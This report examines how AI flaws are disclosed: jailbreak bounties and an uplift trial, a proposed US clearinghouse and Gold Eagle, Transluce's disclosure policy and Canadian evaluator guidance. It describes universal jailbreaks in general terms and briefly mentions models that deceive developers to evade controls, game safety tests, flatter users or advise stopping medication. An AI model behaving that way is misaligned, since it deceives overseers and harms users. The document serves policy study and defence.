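In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past a more practical version of the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. The challenge ran for a week. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom got past the first question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and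 $20,000 partway through the week, and eventually paid the four $55,000 in total.

If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had passed, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from any bounty that finds nothing. On the other hand, participants had help that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while an attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to attacks.

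Anthropic (2025) launched another invitation-only bounty in May, this time limited to CBRN, with a top reward of $25,000. The program tested unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, and a successor program for Claude Opus 4 began four days later. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks elicited information about biological threats. Such reports help with the threat that Anthropic worries about most, because these jailbreaks are already public and need to be fixed quickly.

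Cunningham and colleagues published results from later rounds, in which the top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. They classed an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries on an older design, and four of these got answers to all eight questions. On a newer design, which judged each answer together with the question, they found two in 226,000 queries, about half the rate, and one got answers to all eight. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final version, no one got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight.

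### What a bounty measures

A bounty measures how hard it is for a particular group of people to get a fixed set of answers from one version of a system. Other people may do better. For one of the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty did. They needed a lot of effort and automated tools, and a determined attacker might do the same work with similar tools.

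The result may also depend on which questions are asked. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. It says its protections are weaker against types of CBRN weapons it did not focus on, and against attackers who need only a little help.

A test limited to one field can miss flaws in others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison of several companies' models, found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, when experts guided the search. In the other four fields tested, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, so a biology bounty on both models would have shown only the improvement.

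A successful bypass also does not show uplift, which means that an attacker could do more with the model than with existing tools. The grader compares an answer with what an unprotected model would write. It does not check whether a beginner could use the answer or could have found the same information online.

Anthropic tested this with a jailbreak that an expert red-teamer had recently developed. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours writing a plan to acquire an infectious virus. One group of eight could use only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had a protected model plus a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did about as well as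 the group with only the internet.

Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less useful. The trial had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a written plan is only a first step towards a weapon. Still, the trial was large enough to detect the benefit of the unprotected model, so the jailbreak probably helped people much less than full access would have.

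Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak weakens the model, and OpenAI's experience in cybersecurity supports the warning. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search hardly weakened GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards until the jailbreak no longer worked on any of the tasks. Biology may be different, but a developer cannot dismiss a new jailbreak just because an earlier one weakened the model.

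### How Anthropic used the reports

Private reports are most useful to a developer when they contain the full prompts. According to its safeguards report, Anthropic tested its new classifiers before release on successful attacks from an early bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of those attacks, compared with 93.1% for the previous version. Anthropic could not have run this test with only a general description of each attack.

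The prompts can also serve as training data. Anthropic divided about 16,000 of them by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the result. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked more harmless material, with the rate on one set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

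This is good evidence that a developer can learn quickly from private reports. But the later attacks came from the same round of testing as the earlier ones, and some were probably similar. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find methods that this kind of training cannot stop, and that developing new defences against them could take weeks or months.

The bounty also influenced the decision that the safeguards were good enough to use. Anthropic wrote that the bounty and other testing had found several jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer information than an unprotected model would give, and that it had identified effective fixes for all of them. The public version of the report does not list the jailbreaks or date the fixes, so readers have to trust Anthropic's judgment of the jailbreaks and the fixes.

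### Whether outsiders can check the results

The main objection to private reporting is that outsiders cannot tell how well a company handled a problem if it decides how serious the problem is and fixes it in secret. The company could also leave the problem unfixed, and a finder bound by an NDA could not object in public. In its four bounty announcements, OpenAI described the prizes but did not say whether anyone had won in an earlier round.

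Developers can reply that they publish summaries in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model and what safeguards it has. The card for GPT-5.6 has a long section on safeguards that includes some unflattering results. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find more. Four private organizations also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

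The same section gives no results from the biology bounties. It leaves out how many people took part, whether anyone passed and how long any fix took. The GPT-5.5 round was still running when the card came out, but the two 2025 rounds had started many months earlier. A system card can therefore answer the objection, but this one did so only for the hired and government testers.

Anthropic named the winners of its public challenge, and Cunningham and colleagues reported how many serious attacks testers found and how long they took. They also described some types of attack in general terms, after building defences against them. So a developer can get the full details it needs in private and still publish the results.

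Outsiders can also run their own tests, but a failure to find flaws is hard to interpret. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but many in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK institute had found several in GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. The institute had much more information about the safeguards than ordinary users do, and OpenAI had since tried to fix what the institute found. Either could explain why the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ, and outsiders without the private reports cannot tell which.

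An example from late 2026 suggests how much a developer could safely let people publish. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when OpenAI's separate biology filters were turned off. SecureBio told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published this summary on 2 December.

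Readers learned the kind of weakness and that an outside tester had checked the fix. A bounty could allow a similar summary once the developer had fixed a jailbreak, while keeping the prompts and answers private. The finder would need access to the updated model to repeat the test, and permission to publish the result even if the fix had failed.

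## The case for a government clearinghouse

When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain dangerous requests, OpenAI could change the model. Other findings require work that no AI developer can do. If a model makes it much easier to break into power grids, grid operators need to strengthen their systems, because someone else may soon train a model that can do the same. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a clearinghouse inside the US government, a plan developed through interviews with 66 experts from government, industry and research. People who found a dangerous capability would report it to the clearinghouse, whose staff would assess the report and warn whoever could prepare a defence.

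The proposal's definition of a dual-use capability comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It covers high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Some of these capabilities also help defenders. For example, a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities in a water company's software can help the company fix them.

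### Why the developer is not the only one who needs to know

A patch can remove a software bug, but a model's capability may have no comparable fix. The developer can limit who uses the model, delay its release or guard it better against theft, but these measures mostly delay the capability's spread. Thieves may copy the model, or the developer may release it for anyone to download. Even if neither happens, other developers will eventually build models with the same capability, and at lower cost as training becomes more efficient.

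O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to use that time. Their plan works as long as attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. This is why they want private reports to come before publicity. A warning can still be useful after the news gets out, provided the model remains secure.

The value of a warning depends on what the recipient can do with it. Network defenders can often act quickly, since they can use the same model to find and fix their own bugs. Public health bodies have fewer quick options. They can support work on vaccines or ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully, but a vaccine that takes years to develop won't be ready if attackers gain the same capability in six months. The case for a clearinghouse is strongest where recipients could put an existing defence in place before the capability spreads.

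In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) saw no immediate concern that the models of the time could meaningfully help attackers. They proposed a small office that could warn of emerging threats and grow if the evidence changed. The evidence has since changed. In Anthropic's virus-planning trial, for example, a model without safeguards helped novices write better plans.

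### Who would report, and what they would send

The finders could be a developer's own staff, testers under contract, government evaluators or independent researchers. Only developers of the most powerful models would have to report. Everyone else could do so voluntarily, and employees who thought their company was hiding something would have a separate whistleblowing route.

A limited duty of this kind already existed in 2024. Biden's executive order required developers to send the Commerce Department some test results under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this would last, because the government had previously used that part of the law only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They wanted Congress to pass a proper reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe,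 Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

Under a voluntary version of the proposal, a developer could sign an agreement with the clearinghouse, promising accurate and complete reports. In return, the agencies would promise to keep the information confidential, use it only for agreed purposes and tell the clearinghouse immediately if they broke either promise. The Department of Homeland Security already uses such agreements. They would work for a cooperative company, but the company with the most to hide could decline to sign.

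Each report would give the developer, the model, the sensitivity of the information and the computing power used in training. It would also list all tests of dangerous capabilities, their results and any protective measures. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques, since a thief could use these to build a rival system.

A clearinghouse can do much of its work with less hazardous material than a bounty program needs. Anthropic had to see full jailbreak prompts to block them, while a health agency can begin planning once it knows roughly what a model can do and how good the evidence is. Under the proposal, the clearinghouse would collect only what it needs to send each report to the right people. Someone still has to check the claim, though, and may need the dangerous details to do so.

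By one estimate, a clearinghouse with 15 employees and a budget of $8 million could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. This assumes that most reports come from five to ten companies, each testing its models about four times a year. At the top of the range, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year, which seems manageable. An open form for the public could easily bring in far more. One proposal is to give trusted reporters an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue, but an unknown researcher with an important finding would then have to wait.

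They were less sure where to put the office. In the memo, they chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, mainly because it was already receiving reports under Biden's order, a reason that no longer applies. The US AI Safety Institute was another candidate, and companies might have spoken to it more freely because its parent, NIST, is not a regulator.

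The clearinghouse would pass reports to working groups, one for each type of threat. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear ones. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, would lead on cyberattacks. No existing agency is an obvious choice to lead on models that evade human control, so the clearinghouse would handle those reports itself. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

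### How a report about a biology tool would travel

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary AI tool for biological design. Each new version is better at proposing viruses that would work. Academic biosecurity researchers test the latest version before its release and conclude that it could speed up a weapons programme. They also worry that companies selling synthetic DNA might not catch the tool's designs, because these companies generally compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences, which the designs might not resemble.

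The researchers report the finding to the developer, which must by law report it to the clearinghouse. If the developer doesn't, the researchers can do so themselves. The clearinghouse's staff send the report to the biological working group, whose lead agency has a military laboratory check the finding. A government laboratory is useful because a private researcher might break the law by trying to confirm that a dangerous design works. The lead agency also brings in other bodies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to work out which pathogens the tool could produce and how to prepare for them.

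The agencies ask the developer to restrict the tool to people with an institutional affiliation and a good reason to use it. Meanwhile, DNA companies and researchers develop screening that doesn't rely only on resemblance to known pathogens. The government might also require each design to carry a signed certificate showing what the user asked for, so DNA companies could look for signs of harmful intent. Vaccine researchers could use the tool too.

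In the scenario, other people could build a similar tool within six to twelve months and might release it to everyone. The developer's restrictions would then be much less useful, but better DNA screening would still help. This is a good reason to warn people other than the developer. The scenario is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the laboratory gets a clear answer and the agencies cooperate. A year is also not long to agree on a new screening method and persuade DNA companies around the world to adopt it.

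The other scenario concerns cyberattacks. Before release, a developer finds that its model is much better than earlier ones at breaking into critical infrastructure. It alerts the government, and together they use the model to find and fix weaknesses. An adversary that builds a similar model a year later achieves very little with it. Events in 2026 resembled the first part of this scenario. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes how Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing.

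Anthropic warned defenders without a clearinghouse, so a developer can sometimes do this on its own. But Anthropic had obvious partners, because software companies already know how to receive and fix bugs. A developer with a dangerous biological finding would have more trouble deciding whom to contact.

### The clearinghouse that the United States built

The US government already has a clearinghouse for software bugs, called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with any AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The clearinghouse was to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the results, and help prioritize fixes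 and distribute patches.

The "AI" in the name refers mainly to the tools people use to find bugs. Section 2(d) covers only "software vulnerabilities", which would include a bug in the code around a model, such as the LangChain flaw. On its plain wording, it leaves out jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, so it would not cover a report that a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

Section 3 covers model capabilities, but only in cybersecurity. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to need special attention. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order says that none of this authorizes a licensing requirement. Early access is the closest the order comes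 to O'Brien and colleagues' plan, since the government could learn about a capability before anyone used it. The order has no equivalent for biology and no route for an independent finder to report a finding.

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on 14 July and announced that the initiative had already begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities. It serves federal agencies, critical infrastructure companies and open-source projects, among others, but cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) had named the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as Gold Eagle's managers.

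Reports come in through VINCE, the CERT/CC platform that can also receive FLARE-AI reports. Carnegie Mellon University suggested in July that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of the federal reporting chain. Two months later, CISA launched a replacement for VINCE called VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). An AI flaw report might therefore reach the same inbox as Gold Eagle's software bug reports. But section 2(d) would not require anyone to pass a biological finding to a health agency.

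Even for software, Gold Eagle may be short of staff. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, told Geller in August that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. She also thought the Treasury was the wrong choice to lead it, because researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and already had working relationships with CISA. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead, after cuts that he said had hollowed it out. CISA's position also matters to O'Brien and colleagues' plan, which has it leading on cyberattacks. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force.

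### Reporting before harm and after it

Newer laws require AI developers to report to governments, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to people's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

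California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law covers involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. The law also covers one kind of incident without actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

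Neither law treats the biology tool in the scenario as an incident, because nobody has used it to hurt anyone. Both give officials some earlier information by other means. Large developers in California must send summaries to the state of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice report a model's risks to the AI Office around the time they release it. Neither law includes the second half of O'Brien and colleagues' plan, in which a named agency receives a warning about a particular capability and organizes the defence.

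Kraprayoon and colleagues think incident reports are valuable but also want capability reports, to prevent the worst incidents. For a pandemic this seems plainly right, since the first incident might kill a great many people. But it is hard to decide when to report a capability, because it may improve a little with each version until it becomes dangerous, whereas a death or a blackout is usually obvious. O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines like the 72 hours that a US law allows for reporting serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but for a capability it is harder to say when that period should begin.

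Several of their interviewees feared that a system designed to catch sudden jumps would miss this slow build-up. Many also said, independently, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A cautious company might report everything and overwhelm the clearinghouse's staff, while another might report nothing because it wasn't sure the law would protect it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest clearer standards and, eventually, closer monitoring. They don't try to work out how to test for dangerous capabilities, though the quality of those tests limits how useful a clearinghouse can be.

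### Why a biological finding may never reach the government

Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that the United States has no established way for AI companies and the government to share biological findings. Software companies and officials have years of practice handling cyberattacks. Attempts to misuse biology are far rarer, and much of what the government knows about them is classified. A company may therefore have a worrying test result without knowing whether it matches anything real attackers are trying to do.

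The law can also discourage a company from asking. Export controls restrict sharing information that could help someone build a weapon, and a company that sends such a finding to the wrong person could face civil or criminal penalties. Hersman thinks this makes it safer for companies to stay silent. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar problem with nuclear secrets, where even prompting a model that can infer classified information might lead to prosecution.

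Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would start with biology. Companies would send it information about suspicious users, dangerous prompts and outputs, and new capabilities. Officials would send intelligence back so that companies could concentrate on realistic threats. The center would have secure computers, staff with security clearances, and legal protection for companies that shared information in good faith. She also suggests sending less sensitive versions of its warnings to people without clearances, which would matter a great deal to a hospital or a DNA company.

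This would fix more of the problem than adding biology to Gold Eagle's form, because the main obstacles are classification and legal risk. It would also be slow to build because security clearances take time. Hersman expects the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens. Her plan is designed for companies, so an academic who finds a dangerous capability would still need a way to report it, which O'Brien and colleagues' clearinghouse would provide.

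### Secrecy and political use

Keeping a dangerous finding secret can also hide an agency's failure to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt trade secrets in the reports from public records requests, and they count the option of closed working-group meetings as an advantage of choosing CISA. Their proposal sets no date for publication. A finder who gets no response from CERT/CC can go public, but publishing a hazardous finding to embarrass an agency could do more damage than the agency's delay.

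The clearinghouse could at least publish how many reports it received, how long it took to pass them on and how many led to action. Moussouris wants Gold Eagle to start measuring its results now, because otherwise nobody will know whether it helped. These figures would show whether anyone was reading the reports, but they would be little help in judging whether the response to the most serious one was adequate.

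Governments may also want a dangerous capability for themselves. Trump's order gives the NSA, which exploits software flaws to gather foreign intelligence, an advisory role in the clearinghouse and the final decision on which models count as especially capable at hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States could find credible ways to assure other countries that it will not turn a reported capability into a weapon. Hersman would go further and keep the fusion center out of intelligence collection and law enforcement, which would be easier to check than a promise about intentions.

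Companies also fear that officials will use a report to punish them or favour a competitor. Hersman says trust was low by July, after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 temporarily. She wants firewalls to stop officials from using shared information for punitive regulation or prosecution. But O'Brien and colleagues expect the government to act on what it learns, if necessary by compelling a developer to improve its security. The two aims are compatible only if the law distinguishes between orders that protect the public and penalties for reporting. Congress could write that distinction into a statute. An executive order is a weaker guarantee, as the loss of Biden's reporting rules shows, and Trump's order expressly creates no legally enforceable rights.

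A body outside government would be harder for a president to control and might find it easier to hire people. Both 2024 proposals include this as a fallback, perhaps run by an organization like Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. O'Brien and colleagues still prefer a government office because of the security the reports need. Reports could go to an independent body first, with government specialists seeing the ones that need classified knowledge, but this would add a handover when speed matters most.

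### Finders outside the United States

O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States because most developers of advanced models were there. They left other countries for later research, naming China and the United Kingdom as the next most important. A researcher in Brazil who finds that an American model can help design a pathogen could presumably send a voluntary report. But the researcher might not trust the US government, and could break a local law by sending the details abroad. The Brazilian health ministry would also need a warning, which the plan does not guarantee.

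Moussouris similarly points out that Gold Eagle's attempt to coordinate searches for software bugs won't stop researchers around the world from looking wherever they like and reporting directly to the software's maintainers. Researchers with a finding about a model can likewise still contact the developer first, since O'Brien and colleagues intend the clearinghouse as a minimum and would leave other channels open. The developer could then tell the clearinghouse, but it would have a legal duty to do so only if it were American and Congress created that duty.

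Hersman proposes a network of national bodies to handle warnings that cross borders. It could begin with the existing relationship between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and later include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with both countries. She thinks a single international center would take too long to negotiate. Her network is more realistic, but it would mostly connect countries that already trust one another. A pathogen would spread beyond those countries, so the clearinghouse would also need a version of each warning that it could safely give to everyone else.

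## The case for publishing by default and withholding only hazardous details

Most reports of AI flaws are safe to publish nearly in full. People who favour publishing by default think the public is owed findings about the products it uses, and that anyone who wants to keep part of a finding secret should have to explain what harm the secrecy prevents.

Users can protect themselves from a flaw only if they know about it, and publicity gives the developer a reason to fix it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other researchers also need to see the evidence, because they can learn little from an evaluator's verdict alone. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on safety tests only because it learned to game them in training. Cotra is writing about loss of control, but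 the argument also applies to manipulation or bias, where the methods are about as new.

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has turned this view into a short set of rules, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. The policy aims to warn developers early when that is likely to reduce harm, and to keep Transluce free to publish research that holds them to account. Under the policy, even a private warning needs a justification. By contrast, participants in OpenAI's biology bounties sign an NDA that covers everything they find.

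### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Attackers could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary security holes usually qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that expose dangerous biological or hacking abilities. This category is narrower than the usual meaning of "vulnerability". For example, an attacker could exploit a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write hate speech, but Transluce would normally class the jailbreak as a behavioural flaw.

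Most of the problems that Transluce finds in models and their safeguards are behavioural flaws. They include sycophancy, deception, extremism, harm to users' mental health and the sexual grooming of minors, and can be extremely serious. In many of these cases the model harms its own user without any attacker, and secrecy would mainly keep the user from finding out. Extremism is a partial exception, because a recruiter could learn from a detailed account of how to get a model to produce propaganda.

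The third condition is odd because it is unrelated to how dangerous the flaw is. Presumably Transluce included it because advance notice does little good if the developer can't use the time. AI Frontiers reported that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so most universal jailbreaks should meet the condition. But some may have no quick fix, and some may be impossible to fix in downloaded copies of a model. Read literally, the definition puts a dangerous finding with no fix in the behavioural class, where Transluce doesn't promise the developer any notice. Dropping the third condition for findings that could help someone cause mass harm would solve this.

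### When the developer hears first

Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer before disclosing it publicly, and publishes within 60 days if the system is already in public use. That falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's current 90. Transluce and the developer can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It sets no fixed limit for unreleased models. If the vulnerability seems transferable, Transluce may also warn other developers and the companies that host the affected models.

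Behavioural flaws have no standard notice period. Transluce decides each case by asking questions like these:

- Is there a reasonable and specific fix, or is the flaw an unsolved scientific problem?
- Is the developer likely to fix it during a reasonable period of notice?
- Would keeping it private during that time help or harm public safety?

The answers can conflict. Suppose a chatbot is telling people to stop taking their prescribed medicine, and the developer could stop this within a day by reversing a recent change. The first two answers are reasons to tell the developer privately, but the third is a reason to tell the public, because people are getting the advice now. Giving the developer a day's notice would probably be right here, while 60 days would be indefensible. A fixed notice period for all behavioural flaws would work badly in such cases.

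The finding might also be wrong, which is a good reason to contact the developer that the questions leave out. The developer may know that the tester used an outdated version or misread a setting. The list isn't exhaustive, so Transluce could still give notice for this reason, and doing so would often be worth a few days' delay.

### What Transluce may withhold

Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good. Its examples include child sexual abuse material and specific details that would help someone produce dangerous CBRN materials. It is especially concerned about flaws that nobody can patch, such as those in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It may also give the developer more detail than the public. The examples are mostly about details, but the wording is broad enough to let Transluce withhold the existence of a finding too.

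Another exception protects the evaluation itself. Transluce tries to give developers representative examples they can reproduce, but it may hold back some of its attack prompts. A developer that had them all could block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Transluce can use the withheld prompts to check the repair, but withholding them leaves the developer with fewer examples for training its safeguards.

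Transluce may also skip advance notice for a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy, but users, who have no say in how a company treats researchers, may learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers. The exception for harmful information would still apply, so Transluce could withhold a dangerous prompt even if the developer was uncooperative.

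The exception for binding agreements could undo much of the rest of Transluce's policy. Transluce sometimes needs privileged access to a system, and the developer may ask for an NDA in return. In that case Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Transluce's test would justify withholding only the first kind, but an NDA could cover both.

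### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued the standard in December 2025. The other founding members listed in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) include SecureBio, the research institute RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions.

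AEF-1 mostly covers the conditions evaluators need for a credible test. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. Transluce describes requirement 5.4 as obliging evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. On that description, an evaluator could comply whether it waits 60 days or a year.

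METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful comparison, although it governs a developer's redactions to a report rather than the handling of flaws in general. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and much other confidential data. In exchange, Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to reveal whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

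METR still published an unwelcome conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Readers could also find out where secrecy affected the argument. Transluce's policy has no equivalent rule, so readers of its reports might not know that anything was missing.

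SecureBio's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra, with a private report first and a public summary after the fix, was closer to what Transluce proposes.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for stronger terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these terms, evaluators would keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and the conditions of their access. If companies accepted these terms, Transluce would have less need for its exception for binding agreements.

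### Canada's guidance on selective disclosure

Canada's AI safety institute also treats openness as the default. Its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is on the website of ISED, the federal innovation department, and is part of a series by members of an international network of government institutes. AISI, the UK member, had earlier said that what to share was still an open question. The network's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, where deciding what to share is hardest.

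The Canadian institute wants evaluators to maximize transparency by default. At a minimum, they should publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. They should then decide how much more to share with each of three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the result, but not details that would help someone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organizations, can see more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

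The guidance describes three kinds of material to withhold. One is test data with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can instead explain how they made and checked the data, perhaps with some invented examples. Another is anything about a jailbreak that would help people misuse a model, including details that would let a reader work out the method. Developers and government institutes could receive those details securely.

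The third is ordinary test questions, which may end up in the training data of later models and make the test useless. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The institute therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the problem substantially, though evaluators still disagree about how much. This would withhold more than Transluce's exception for a subset of attack prompts, and it can apply to harmless questions.

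Canada and Transluce differ most on jailbreaks. Transluce expects to disclose a security vulnerability publicly, usually within 60 days, unless one of its exceptions applies. The Canadian guidance sets no date for publishing withheld details. That is sensible for weapon instructions, but a jailbreak that no longer works on any model could be useful to other researchers, and nothing in the guidance prompts an evaluator to reconsider withholding it.

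### Two findings taken through the policy

Suppose Transluce tests several popular chatbots and finds that one often praises users' plans to put their savings into an obviously bad investment. Transluce would treat this sycophancy as a behavioural flaw. Developers can make sycophancy less common, but no specific fix removes it, and the company might not achieve much in two months. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the finding, while users could switch to another chatbot or at least stop trusting its praise. These considerations favour publishing as soon as the work is ready, with at most a few days' notice so the developer can check it for mistakes.

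Everyone would get the same report. Following the Canadian guidance, it would name the versions tested and explain how Transluce decided that an answer was sycophantic. It would include example conversations, with sensitive personal information removed. It might omit some prompts so that Transluce could use them to test the next version.

It would also need confidence intervals if people are going to use it to choose a product. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may be no better. If Transluce published a ranking based on a gap that small, it could lead people to choose a chatbot that was just as sycophantic.

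Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that makes a public chatbot give a beginner accurate help with a dangerous pathogen. People widely agree this is undesirable, and the developer can probably block the method. If Transluce also has evidence of meaningful uplift, the finding is a security vulnerability.

On the first day, Transluce would send the developer the jailbreak and enough examples to reproduce the problem, but hold back a few prompts so it could test the developer's fix. It might also warn other developers whose models seemed likely to have the same weakness.

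By day 60, unless Transluce and the developer had agreed on an extension, Transluce would normally tell the public which model was affected, what general kind of danger it had found and whether the fix worked. It could publish the jailbreak only if it no longer helped anyone, and it should never publish the answers about the pathogen. If the developer had done nothing, Transluce could announce that too.

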